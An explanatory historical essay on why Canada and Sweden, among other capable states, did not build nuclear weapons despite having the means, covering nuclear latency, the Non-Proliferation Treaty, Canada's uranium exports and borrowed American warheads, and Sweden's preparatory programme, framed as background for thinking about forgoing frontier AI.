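# Why Canada, Sweden and Switzerland Did Not Build Nuclear Weapons, and What This Suggests About Forgoing Frontier AI

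## What a bomb required and what it means to forgo one

A nuclear weapon releases energy from the nuclei of atoms, and one bomb can destroy a city. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many others, including Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, had the science, industry and money to build them but have none. Canada took part in the wartime work but never began a weapons programme of its own. Sweden did preparatory work on a bomb until about 1968. Switzerland did not formally end its small planning effort until 1988.

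Few officials in the early 1960s expected the number of nuclear states to stay as low as it has. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recalls in a 2023 essay for Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 of 15 to 25 states with military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The secret study behind the warning listed eight states likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, including Sweden. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that some 31 countries have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Robichaud draws the lesson for artificial intelligence that a technology can be possible without its spread being inevitable. Whether that lesson applies to frontier AI, meaning the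 most capable general-purpose systems of the day, depends partly on what nuclear restraint consisted of.

### The four requirements

A state that wanted a bomb needed fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. It also needed a working weapon design and a way to deliver the weapon, such as an aircraft or missile. Finally, its government had to give the order to build it, because no research institute could commit the money or accept the diplomatic consequences on its own.

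Secrecy did little to protect the science behind a bomb design. In March 1946 a board of consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed international control of the new technology. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) noted that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings. A programme still needed engineers, metallurgists and people who could run a very large project, but it did not strictly need a test explosion. The historian Thomas Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, points out that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Japan without testing one first, and that Israel is thought to have produced weapons without any test.

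How much delivery mattered depended on what the weapon was for. The American political scientist Stephen Meyer, whose model Jonter borrows, leaves delivery out of his definition of a weapons programme because a state can use a bomb without long-range missiles or large bombers. Suitable aircraft mattered much more to an army that planned, as Sweden's did, to use small nuclear weapons against an invading force.

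Fissile material was the bottleneck in building a bomb. Knowledge spreads through journals and people, but a state has to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium in large specialised plants, or persuade someone else to supply it. Barnard and colleagues stressed that uranium is the only natural substance able to maintain a chain reaction, and that control would have been far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Robichaud also calls enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor, which is why the plants that produce them receive special scrutiny. In 1955 Sweden's defence researchers concluded that the country could make a bomb if it had access to plutonium, which proved difficult to obtain.

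### Reactors that served two purposes

A state could get fissile material by enriching uranium. It could also run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel (reprocessing). The reactor route appealed to middle-sized industrial countries in the 1950s because they wanted reactors for electricity anyway.

The choice of reactor then determined how much the country depended on others. A light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water, needs enriched uranium as fuel, and in the 1950s and 1960s that came mainly from the United States. A heavy-water reactor uses water containing a heavier form of hydrogen and runs on natural uranium, so a country with its own uranium deposits could fuel one without imports. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), Swedish planners chose heavy water because they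 wanted to be self-sufficient, as American export controls made imported uranium hard to get, especially for a buyer who wanted weapons. But heavy water is itself difficult to produce, and a country without a plant for it still depended on a foreign supplier.

At the end of the 1950s, the United States made the alternative, light-water reactors, cheaper to run by lowering the price of enriched uranium. It required each buyer to promise not to use the material for weapons. Weapons-grade material is also harder to obtain from the spent fuel of a light-water reactor. A government that only wanted the cheapest electricity would therefore end up further from a bomb, even if it had not considered the question of weapons.

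Civilian and military heavy-water programmes had most of their steps in common. Barnard and colleagues described the peaceful and the military development of atomic energy as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The same mines, reactors and trained chemists could serve a power company or a weapons laboratory, and a state could put off saying which purpose it had in mind. Sweden planned for this fairly openly in its internal papers. Under a 1949 agreement between the defence research institute and the state-controlled atomic energy company, the civilian programme was to take a form that parliament could later turn to weapons. The overlap also makes a heavy-water reactor poor evidence of what its owners intended.

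### Latency

Nuclear latency is the ability to build nuclear weapons within a limited time without having built them. By Meyer's definition, as Jonter reports it, a state has latent capability once it could carry out a programme aimed at producing at least one nuclear explosive a year, on average, for several years. For the first explosive, Meyer allowed up to six years for a country with no nuclear infrastructure, two to three years for one with a modest amount, and at most two years for one that had everything except the weapons factory.

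Latency is loosely defined, so these figures are less precise than they look. Meyer's approach yielded 35 latent states in 1982, while Robichaud refers to about two dozen that retain some latency as a hedge today, and the difference probably comes more from definitions than from events. Jonter dates Sweden's latent capability to 1955, two years earlier than Meyer did, but also notes that Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water when it gave up its plans in 1968. These statements can both be true because latency is the ability to start, and a country can have it with much work still to do. Saying that Sweden could have built the bomb therefore means that it could have done so given some number of years and a large sum of money.

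Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons once it physically could. Canada, which never built a bomb, already fit this claim poorly. In 1946 the committee that passed the consultants' report to the Secretary of State had seriously doubted that other nations could arm themselves within five years, but it expressly excepted Canada and Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952.

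Scholars later turned Healey's remark into a hypothesis that technological capability sooner or later leads to a bomb. Jonter answers it with a list of ten countries that reached a fairly advanced latent stage and stopped there, including Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Australia and Brazil. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that some countries take longer than others, or that the outcome depends on how advanced the infrastructure is. Jonter concedes that the Swedish case does not disprove the hypothesis, because Sweden might still build a weapon in some future crisis. This defence seems weak, though, because a prediction that allows any delay does little to explain why India and Pakistan went on to build weapons while Sweden and Switzerland did not.

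Meyer's own account leaves more room for choice. He separates the decision to acquire the capability from the later decision to manufacture weapons. He says a latent state that perceives a threat can begin a weapons programme, step up its research, wait and watch, seek protection from a nuclear-armed state, or ignore the threat, and it can do several of these at once.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the umbrella

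From 1968 states had a formal way to forgo nuclear weapons. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept inspections. In return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. All parties, including those with weapons, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The treaty is unequal by design. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so any country still deciding after that date could join only as a state without weapons. France and China stayed out for years, as did several countries with weapons programmes under way.

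Under these inspections, known as safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's accounts of its nuclear material against what inspectors find on site, to detect any diversion from peaceful use to weapons. Barnard and colleagues thought in 1946 that inspection alone could never be enough. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant of one type and expected mutual suspicion to wreck the system, so they wanted an international agency to take over the dangerous activities. Governments never adopted that plan, and the safeguards that followed are more modest. Under the basic agreement a state declares its own materials and sites, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had all hidden work from it. Those discoveries led to a stricter voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 137 states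 had both the full basic agreement and the protocol in force during 2024, and for 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Even perfect inspection would not remove latency, because the treaty permits enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. None of these treaty arrangements existed in the 1950s and most of the 1960s, when Sweden was deciding, and the conditions that mattered then were those a supplier attached to a particular sale.

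A nuclear umbrella, unlike safeguards against undetected weapons work, affects whether a state wants a bomb. An umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend another state with nuclear weapons if necessary, or the other state's belief that it would. NATO, the American-led alliance that Canada helped found in 1949, provides a formal umbrella. Robichaud describes such arrangements as an exchange of protection for nuclear restraint. Belief in protection can have a similar effect without a promise. Sweden was outside NATO, and Jonter found no evidence that the United States ever told Sweden of its private readiness to help against a Soviet attack. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have concluded that the American umbrella covered them.

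### Four ways of being without a bomb

The phrase "did not build nuclear weapons" covers four different conditions. A state may be unable to build one because it lacks the material, industry or skilled people. It may be able to build one but never seriously consider doing so as a government. It may keep the option open by continuing preparatory work or putting off the decision, which is usually called hedging when it is deliberate. Or it may renounce the weapon in a public commitment that others can hold it to.

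Only a state that could build a bomb can forgo one, so inability doesn't count as forgoing. The other conditions all do, but they differ greatly as evidence. The history of a country where the question never arose can help explain why nobody asked, but it is weak evidence of what would change a government's mind. A country that spent years preparing and then stopped is better evidence of that. Postponement is the hardest to interpret, because a government that has quietly lost interest and one that is waiting for a better moment may behave the same way for a decade.

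A state can reverse its renunciation of nuclear weapons. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In May, the treaty's five-yearly review conference had ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president largely blamed a sentence about Iran. Still, a state that withdraws must announce it and give its reasons to the UN Security Council, unlike a state that has only postponed a decision about the bomb.

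Sweden is the easiest of the three to classify. It kept the option of building a bomb open through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, then renounced it by signing the NPT in August 1968. Switzerland kept the option open for longer, and its planning formally ended two decades after the treaty opened for signature. For part of that period, however, Switzerland may have been unable to build a bomb rather than choosing not to.

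Provisionally, Canada fits best among the countries that never considered a bomb of their own. Robichaud appears to disagree, naming it with Sweden and Australia as an early mover among the dozen countries that "seriously considered or pursued" nuclear weapons. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as considering, since officials can discuss a weapon, and soldiers can ask for one, without the government ever treating a national programme as a real option. Bleek counts exploring a programme separately from launching one. Nobody suggests that Canada launched a programme, but it is unclear whether it explored one.

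## How Canada helped build the bomb and never made its own

Canada entered the nuclear field because Britain asked it to. In 1942 Britain's secret atomic weapons project, code-named Tube Alloys, had its laboratory in Cambridge, within range of German bombers. The British wanted to move the group to the United States, but the Americans, whose own work was by then ahead of Britain's, refused. Canada was close to the American sites and had skilled workers and uranium. *Atomic Middle Power* (Khazaeli, 2018), a doctoral thesis on Canadian nuclear exports, points out that the only known sources of uranium outside Nazi-held territory were Canada and the Belgian Congo.

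The Canadian physicist George Laurence, of the government's National Research Council in Ottawa, had already come fairly close to building a reactor. From 1940 to 1942 he spent his spare time trying to start a chain reaction with ten tonnes of carbon and 450 kilograms of borrowed uranium powder. According to Legion Magazine's *Entering The Nuclear Age*, he might have been the first to succeed if he had had purer materials and worked full time. Enrico Fermi did it first, in Chicago in December 1942.

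Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King left the British request to C.D. Howe, the minister in charge of war production, who approved it by saying "Okay, let's go." The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) dates the decision to 17 August 1942. Khazaeli writes that the government discussed the matter that day and agreed on 2 September. Winning the war was clearly one motive. A British visitor remembered that King looked terrified when he heard that the first country with such a weapon would win. But C.J. Mackenzie, the president of the research council, later said that the main reason for the decision was the value of atomic energy in peacetime, and that he had never expected the project to finish in time to matter in the war. Hindsight may have influenced his recollection, though it fits what he and Howe did after the war.

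### Uranium, heavy water and two reactors

The British team settled in Montreal and worked with Canadian and French scientists to design a heavy-water reactor that would produce plutonium. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined the Montreal Laboratory's work to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Canada was not a signatory, but Howe became the Canadian member of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the partners exchanged information, as Nikkei Voice's *Mackenzie King opens the atomic Pandora's box* recounts.

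Canada's main job, however, was to supply uranium. A private company, Eldorado, owned a recently closed radium mine near Great Bear Lake in the Northwest Territories, where the ore also contained uranium. The mine reopened, and the ore travelled thousands of kilometres to Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope, Ontario. Howe wanted the government to take over the company secretly, so from July 1942 two trusted agents spent 18 months buying its roughly four million shares from individual holders. But a British delegate reported that Howe would not mind Canada having no large share of control, as long as Britain had it, alone or with the Americans.

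Port Hope also refined ore from the Congo and the United States, so the refinery probably mattered more to the first bombs than the Canadian mine did. Some of the Dene, the Indigenous people Eldorado employed to carry the ore, believe uranium from Great Bear Lake went into the Hiroshima bomb. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that some historians dispute this, including Robert Bothwell, who wrote a history of Eldorado and doubts the uranium was pure enough.

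The mining company Cominco made heavy water at Trail, British Columbia, for the Manhattan Project and kept selling it until 1956. Unlike Sweden, Canada therefore had domestic supplies of both uranium and heavy water, the two materials a heavy-water reactor needs.

The first Canadian reactor, ZEEP (Zero Energy Experimental Pile), started up at Chalk River, Ontario, on 5 September 1945. It was the first to operate outside the United States, but it came a month too late to contribute to the war. ZEEP could show that the design worked, but it made almost no plutonium, because a reactor's plutonium output depends on how much heat it produces and ZEEP produced barely any. Its successor, NRX (National Research Experimental), could make plutonium in quantity. It started in 1947 with a planned output of 20 megawatts. As a rule of thumb, a natural-uranium reactor makes a little under one gram of plutonium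 for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. Running all year at 20 megawatts, NRX would have made six or seven kilograms, about enough for one bomb.

In 1945 Canada was latent in Meyer's sense, but still several years from a bomb. It had no stock of fissile material until some time after 1947, and the Americans had kept the design of the bomb to themselves. Claims that Canada could have built a bomb in 1945 therefore need some care. Legion Magazine counts it among three countries that had the know-how to build one at the end of the war, and Khazaeli credits it with the industrial capacity too.

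### What Howe told Parliament

When a member of the House of Commons asked about atomic bombs on 5 December 1945, Howe answered that Canada had made none and that "we have no intention of manufacturing atomic bombs". This one-sentence reply is the closest thing to a founding statement of Canadian policy, and Khazaeli found no record of any significant debate before or after it. Louis St-Laurent, who succeeded King as prime minister, likewise said in 1949 that Canada had not wanted to make, own or use atomic bombs.

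Howe's other remarks from those months make the policy look less firm. In August 1945, according to Evening Post's *Atomic Blast* (1945), he said that Canada had made essential parts of the bomb but had chosen, for security reasons, not to ask for the complete details. In June 1946, according to The Press' *Canada Could Make Bomb* (1946), he told the Commons that Canada had enough skill to design and produce a bomb "if we wished to", and that 30 men in the country could follow the whole process of atomic energy. TIME's *The Dominion*, apparently reporting the same debate, says Howe added that nobody in Canada knew how the Americans made their bombs. He also doubted very much that Canadian ordnance staff would make one of their own, but said that this would be "up to the military forces".

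Howe seems more likely to have been describing the situation in December 1945, when nobody was planning a bomb, than announcing a choice. If the cabinet had ruled out a bomb in 1945, Howe, its most powerful economic minister, would hardly have left the matter to the soldiers six months later.

The armed forces do not seem to have taken up the invitation. Their chief scientist was Omond Solandt, a physiologist who had spent late 1945 in Nagasaki and Hiroshima studying casualties for the British government. As founding head of the Defence Research Board, Solandt made it a priority to lecture officers, industrialists and doctors on what an atomic attack would do to Canadian cities. *From Nagasaki to Toronto* (Ridler, 2009) quotes his 1958 summary that Canada had not embarked on a weapons programme, but that its forces had to be ready to fight in atomic wars and that helping them was the board's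 central role.

### Whether there was a decision to explain

Khazaeli argues that the Canadian government never decided whether to build the bomb, since it "did not seriously consider or debate the option". Most accounts of Canadian restraint ask why Canada decided against the bomb, which in Khazaeli's view is the wrong question.

Khazaeli reaches this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. In the late 1940s there was no taboo or treaty against nuclear weapons and no penalty for building them, which counts against the common explanation that Canadians felt bound by norms. Canada's reputation as a peacekeeper, which writers often cite, dates only from the Suez crisis of 1956 and Lester Pearson's Nobel Peace Prize the year after. Khazaeli also doubts that cost was the reason, since Canada had the sixth-highest output per head in the world in 1950 and much poorer countries later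 paid for nuclear weapons. Nor is she persuaded that Canada chose American protection over a national bomb, because its geography gave it that protection whether it wanted it or not.

Khazaeli argues that nobody raised the subject because Canadian leaders were used to being a junior partner and had no ambition to be a great power. Her best evidence is their reaction to the McMahon Act of 1946, the American law that cut off wartime allies from weapons information. The British were furious and went on to build their own bomb, while the Canadian government barely reacted.

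Others had said something similar before her. The political scientist Jon McLin wrote in 1967 that Canada had abstained less by deliberate choice than "by unconscious assumption". The military historian Sean Maloney, in a 2007 book on Canada's nuclear weapons, found no hint that anyone had seriously considered a purely Canadian production programme before 1955. Maloney's finding supports her view more strongly because he thinks Canadian nuclear policy was more strategic than Khazaeli does.

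The two historians who worked most closely on the early archives complicate this account a little. Buckley's *Canada's Early Nuclear Policy* (2000) warns against simple explanations and attributes much of the outcome to chance and personality, though his publisher calls it a decision "unique among pioneer atomic powers". Khazaeli herself cites Buckley on Marcel Cadieux, a diplomat who became secretary to the government's advisory panel on atomic energy. Cadieux argued that Canada should leave the production of nuclear weapons to the United States, because making them would invite Soviet retaliation and leave the country less secure. Arnold Heeney, the government's most senior civil servant, also thought that nuclear arms were best left to the great powers. Their arguments against building a bomb suggest that officials had considered the possibility.

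Bothwell's histories, as Khazaeli uses them, fit her argument better. They describe a postwar government preoccupied with other nuclear business, chiefly regaining control of its uranium from its allies and building an industry around Chalk River. When the British pressed for more Canadian ore, Howe, who had been easy-going in 1942, refused angrily. But Bothwell also describes how Howe, Mackenzie and W.J. Bennett largely ran atomic policy between 1953 and 1957, with Bennett taking commercial questions to the board but keeping diplomacy private. Three men who see each other often can settle a question without recording it, so the lack of a recorded debate is weaker evidence than it would be in a government that put its discussions in writing.

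On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the cabinet never made a decision about building a bomb, but not the stronger claim that Canadians never considered one. A few officials thought about it long enough to see objections, and nobody with power argued for it. The lack of debate does not show that modest ambitions, rather than other causes, explain why Canada had no bomb. The question may not have come up because the answer seemed obvious, and American protection could have made it obvious, as McLin also believed.

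This is also evidence that Canada did not "explore" a weapons programme of its own in the way Sweden did. Robichaud's description of Canada as a country that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons does fit its later effort to acquire American ones.

### Material for other countries' bombs

Canada kept supplying uranium for American and British weapons for two decades after the war. By 1959 its uranium sales had brought in $300 million. Khazaeli cites an estimate that the material was enough for 15,000 bombs, and the campaign group Science for Peace estimates that 20,000 had been made mainly from Canadian uranium by 1965. Both figures come from critics of the trade and are probably rough, but even a fraction of either would be a large arsenal.

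Minister Howe said openly in 1953 that Canada was not engaged in military development but that the work at Chalk River was important to such development. Officials believed that the West needed a nuclear deterrent, and the revenue helped pay for reactor research.

Chalk River also shipped used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium to the Savannah River plant in South Carolina between 1959 and 1964, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The plant processed the material and blended it into the American weapons programme's stocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. By that measure, Canada exported enough plutonium for about 31 bombs.

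Canada's reactors produced enough plutonium to meet Meyer's threshold for latency, which was at least one explosive a year. If the 252 kilograms had built up evenly from the start of NRX in 1947 to the last shipment in 1964, the rate would be about 14 kilograms a year, or nearly two significant quantities. Canada mainly lacked a plant to separate the plutonium from the fuel. Chalk River had closed its small extraction laboratory in 1954, so a weapons programme would have had to build a larger one. Canada had the chemists and money to do that, and the shipments make it hard to argue that a shortage of material held it back after the 1950s.

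In 1965 the government ruled that all future nuclear exports must be for peaceful purposes. Canada gave up less by this than it might seem, because American military demand for uranium had already slowed by 1959. For the previous twenty years, Canada had no objection to nuclear weapons strong enough to stop it helping to make them. Khazaeli uses this against the idea that horror at Hiroshima explains Canadian restraint. Prime Minister King did feel horror at the bomb, and days after the first test explosion in July 1945 he wrote of a Frankenstein that could destroy the human race. But that horror evidently did not extend to what allies did with Canadian uranium.

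### American warheads with Canadian forces

The first nuclear weapons based in Canada were American bombs under American command. In the summer of 1950, the United States sent 43 bombers and 11 to 15 atomic bombs to Goose Bay in Labrador without the Canadian public's knowledge, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons*. That November, an American bomber with engine trouble dropped its bomb over the St Lawrence River. The bomb's conventional explosive went off and scattered about 45 kilograms of uranium.

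Canadian officers soon wanted such weapons for their own units, to use against Soviet bombers that would cross Canada on the way to American targets. *Secrets of the BOMARC* (Maloney, 2014) traces this interest to at least 1954, when the Defence Research Board foresaw a need for a nuclear-armed high-altitude anti-aircraft missile. In July 1957, senior Canadian air force officers watched the United States fire a Genie, a nuclear anti-aircraft rocket, over the Nevada desert. The army and the air force spent these years arguing over which American missile Canada should buy and who would operate it. Going by Maloney's account, neither service proposed that Canada make the warheads.

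The government took much longer to decide whether to accept American nuclear warheads. John Diefenbaker, prime minister from 1957, joined the United States in a combined air defence command, NORAD, and agreed to buy the Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. Talks on warheads for the Bomarc and four other weapons began in 1959. Diefenbaker then hesitated for years, which Khazaeli attributes mostly to public opinion, and the missiles arrived without their warheads. The dispute helped bring down the government in February 1963. Pearson, who won the election that followed, signed a warhead agreement with Washington on 16 August.

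Warheads reached the Bomarc base at North Bay, Ontario, between 31 December 1963 and 11 January 1964, according to *Canada's Bomarc Missiles*. The base at La Macaza, Quebec, received its warheads in the first half of January, and the warheads left both bases in April and May 1972. Canada had the missiles themselves from roughly 1960 to 1972, the dates that general accounts often give. Canadian forces were equipped with four types of American nuclear weapons.

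| Weapon | Where | Yield of one warhead | Years with warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomarc anti-aircraft missile (56 missiles) | Ontario and Quebec | 10 kilotons | December 1963 to May 1972 |
| Genie rocket, carried by the Voodoo interceptor | Canada | about 1.5 kilotons | 1965 to July 1984 |
| Honest John artillery rocket (16 warheads) | West Germany | 2 kilotons | 1964 to 1970 |
| Bombs for the Starfighter strike aircraft (perhaps 90 to 210) | Western Europe | 5 kilotons to possibly 1.45 megatons | 1964 to 1971 or 1972 |

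The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so the largest of the Starfighter's bombs may have been almost a hundred times as powerful. The Canadian Encyclopedia dates the end of the Starfighter's nuclear role to 1972, while the peace group COAT dates it to 1971. The end of the Genie is better documented. The Montreal Gazette's *Canada Quietly Gives Up Last Nuclear Weapons* (1984) reported that the Defence Department had confirmed in November 1984 that the last warheads on Canadian soil, an estimated 55, had gone back to the United States in July.

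Canada still had no bomb of its own. Under the 1963 agreement, American personnel kept custody of all the warheads, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Canada and the United States both had to authorise any launch from Canadian soil, so Canada could block a launch but could not order one alone. Canada ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1969 as a state without nuclear weapons, and its air force kept American ones for another fifteen years.

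Canadian governments never quite settled on how to describe this. In a 1978 speech quoted by Canada Commons, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the United Nations that Canada was the first country able to build nuclear weapons that "chose not to do so", and also the first nuclear-armed country to give them up. He was presenting the events of 1945 as a choice, though they had hardly been one at the time. In 1982, with Trudeau in office again and the Genies still in place, Canadian diplomats had instructions to say that Canada was not a nuclear power and never had been. Colbourn and Sayle's *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?* calls such governments "nuclear Victorians" because they would not publicly discuss what they did in private.

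Trudgen (2012), drawing on two other scholars, writes in *A Canadian Approach* that Canada rejected its own weapon but accepted almost every part of the American nuclear infrastructure. The loan of American warheads may well have removed any later pressure for a Canadian bomb, since it gave the air force what it was asking for. But the loan cannot explain why Canada built no bomb in the first decade, when no such offer existed.

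### The reactor in India

Canada's largest contribution to the spread of nuclear weapons was unintended. It began nuclear cooperation with India in 1956 and later supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, based on the design of NRX. India used CIRUS to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. Because the two reactors were so similar, the test is also the best available evidence that NRX could have made plutonium for a Canadian bomb.

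Canadian officials knew a buyer might misuse a reactor. The legal scholar Constance Hunt, cited by Khazaeli, found few concrete pledges of peaceful use in the export treaties Canada signed between 1957 and 1965. Strict conditions would have been unusual at the time, and the international inspectorate did not exist until 1957. Canada also wanted customers for an expensive new industry. The foreign ministry conceded in 1976 that the early agreements had "proved unsatisfactory" because they lacked effective inspections.

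After the test, Canada condemned India and banned nuclear trade with it. Canada also pressed other exporters to tighten their rules, and Khazaeli credits this with helping create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Canada attached its own safeguards to its exports when most suppliers did not. Buyers had to renounce nuclear weapons and, later, be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

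The new rules changed the terms of sale more than the technology. CANDU, the power reactor that Canada sells abroad, runs on natural uranium and heavy water, as NRX did. Its operators can change the fuel at full power, so they could remove some early, when its plutonium is most suitable for weapons, without shutting the reactor down. The main barriers are inspection and the buyer's promise not to use the reactor for weapons. The Canadian Encyclopedia therefore goes too far when it claims that Canadian reactors have since the war been designed so that they cannot be used to make nuclear weapons. In November 2012 Canada relaxed its conditions for India and agreed to sell it uranium, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty.

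## How Sweden prepared for a bomb for twenty years and did not build it

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish armed forces asked for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. The request came from the Supreme Commander's representative on the council of FOA, the national defence research institute, which was then just over four months old. By the following summer, according to Jonter, 27 researchers in FOA's physics department and 27 outsiders were working on the subject. Most of them studied how Sweden could protect itself against a nuclear attack, but from the start FOA also wanted to know whether Sweden could make a bomb.

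### From the first request to a feasible weapon

In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and obtain plutonium as a by-product. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs and getting civilian energy as the by-product. Swedish planning followed Ljunggren's idea for most of the next twenty years.

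FOA finished its first study of a Swedish bomb in 1948, three months after the Chief of the Defence Staff ordered it. Its researchers preferred plutonium to enriched uranium, which they thought far too complex and expensive to produce. They imagined a large reactor making about a kilogram of plutonium a day, enough for five to ten bombs a year. Much of this was guesswork, and as late as 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of physics, could say only that a bomb contained between 10 and 50 kilograms of plutonium.

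The government had meanwhile founded AB Atomenergi in 1947 to develop civilian nuclear power. The state owned four-sevenths of it and 24 industrial companies owned the rest. Under the agreement that FOA and the company signed in December 1949, AB Atomenergi was responsible for the uranium, fuel, reactors and reprocessing needed to produce plutonium, and for a supply of heavy water that no foreign seller had the right to inspect. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal and design the weapon.

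Jonter later went through AB Atomenergi's archive, interviewed eight people who had been involved, and found the partnership looser than the agreement suggests. The company's engineers mostly wanted to produce heat and electricity, and did little weapons work beyond the studies FOA ordered. Until the mid-1950s, neither side knew how far the other had got in separating plutonium. A FOA chemist remembered doing it in 1954, while the company dated its own separation of 1.5 milligrams to 1955.

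In 1954 the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. In November 1955 Magnusson completed the study that found them feasible. At a conference in Geneva that summer, the United States had released previously secret data, which allowed FOA to reduce its estimate of the plutonium in each bomb from at least 10 kilograms to 6. The weapon would weigh about 100 kilograms, light enough for a missile or a torpedo. Making three a year would require 600 to 700 staff, 250 million kronor to build the plants and 30 million a year to run them. (A dollar was worth about five kronor.) Magnusson expected the work to take eight to ten years, perhaps two years less if Sweden hurried.

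Sweden still lacked the plutonium for a bomb. Its only reactor was small and ran on uranium borrowed from France and heavy water bought from Norway, and Swedish chemists had separated only traces of plutonium.

### One set of plants for electricity and weapons

In 1956 parliament approved a civilian nuclear programme meant to make Sweden self-sufficient, with five or six reactors in ten years. If it worked, the country would also have nearly everything it needed for a bomb, and no foreign supplier could object.

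The two purposes were harder to combine in the reactor itself. Plutonium for weapons should be almost pure plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, which makes a bomb harder to design. FOA wanted no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240, so the operator would have to change the fuel often. A power company, however, saves money by leaving fuel in as long as possible. In January 1958 AB Atomenergi told FOA that a separate reactor for weapons would be technically and economically better than one serving both purposes, and its later studies reached the same conclusion. Ljunggren's idea had therefore lost much of its economic case before parliament first voted on the weapons question. But while the government was still undecided about weapons, a separate reactor would have had no civilian use to justify it.

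The uranium came from shale in central Sweden. The deposits were huge but held only 200 to 300 grams of uranium per tonne of rock. After a pilot plant at Kvarntorp, the company built a works at Ranstad designed to produce 120 tonnes of uranium a year. A government advisory body had found in 1959 that Swedish uranium would cost 70 per cent more than imports from the United States, but most of its members wanted to go ahead for self-sufficiency. Ranstad opened in 1965 and produced about 213 tonnes in all.

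Sweden's first power reactor, at Ågesta south of Stockholm, started in July 1963. Most of its 65-megawatt output heated the suburb of Farsta. Its operators could not change the fuel while it was running, which made it a poor source of weapons plutonium. In 1961 a working party under the Supreme Commander had calculated that Ågesta could still yield 18 to 20 kilograms a year, enough for two weapons, if the operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual.

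Marviken, a much larger reactor on the Baltic coast, looked more promising. Its designers intended it to refuel while running, and the engineering company ASEA calculated in 1962 that it could make 125 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. The refuelling system does not prove a military purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009) quotes the manager of reactor projects, Peter Margen, who recalled that his team wanted it "for purely economic reasons". He wrote that the military advantage came up in discussions with the company's management, but never as an instruction.

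Marviken never ran. The engineers kept changing the design and settled on superheating the steam, which required enriched uranium. The company ordered this fuel from Britain in 1964. The superheating system turned out to be unsafe, and removing it would have cost 40 million kronor. The project ended in May 1970.

Two other planned plants, one for heavy water and one for reprocessing, were never built, and a meeting between FOA and AB Atomenergi in October 1960 helps explain why. American heavy water was cheap but came with inspections. Norwegian heavy water came without inspections, but the supply might not be sufficient. A Swedish heavy-water plant would have solved this problem, but Harry Brynielsson, AB Atomenergi's managing director, said there was no civilian need for one. He also questioned why his company should pay the whole 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant. Magnusson answered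 that the armed forces were unlikely to pay it either.

The company abandoned its heavy-water project the following year. It did design a reprocessing plant for Sannäs, on the west coast, that would separate 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. By 1962 the estimated cost had risen to 116 million kronor. The company bought the land but never built the plant. Sweden was a partner in a European reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium, so the power industry could manage without its own.

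### Protection research

By 1958 FOA thought it knew enough for parliament to decide, and in July it presented two research programmes. The device programme would lead to a Swedish weapon, with a prototype in 1966. It needed 395 staff and about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965. If parliament refused, the protection programme would study how to defend the country against other states' nuclear weapons. It needed 283 staff and 100 million kronor.

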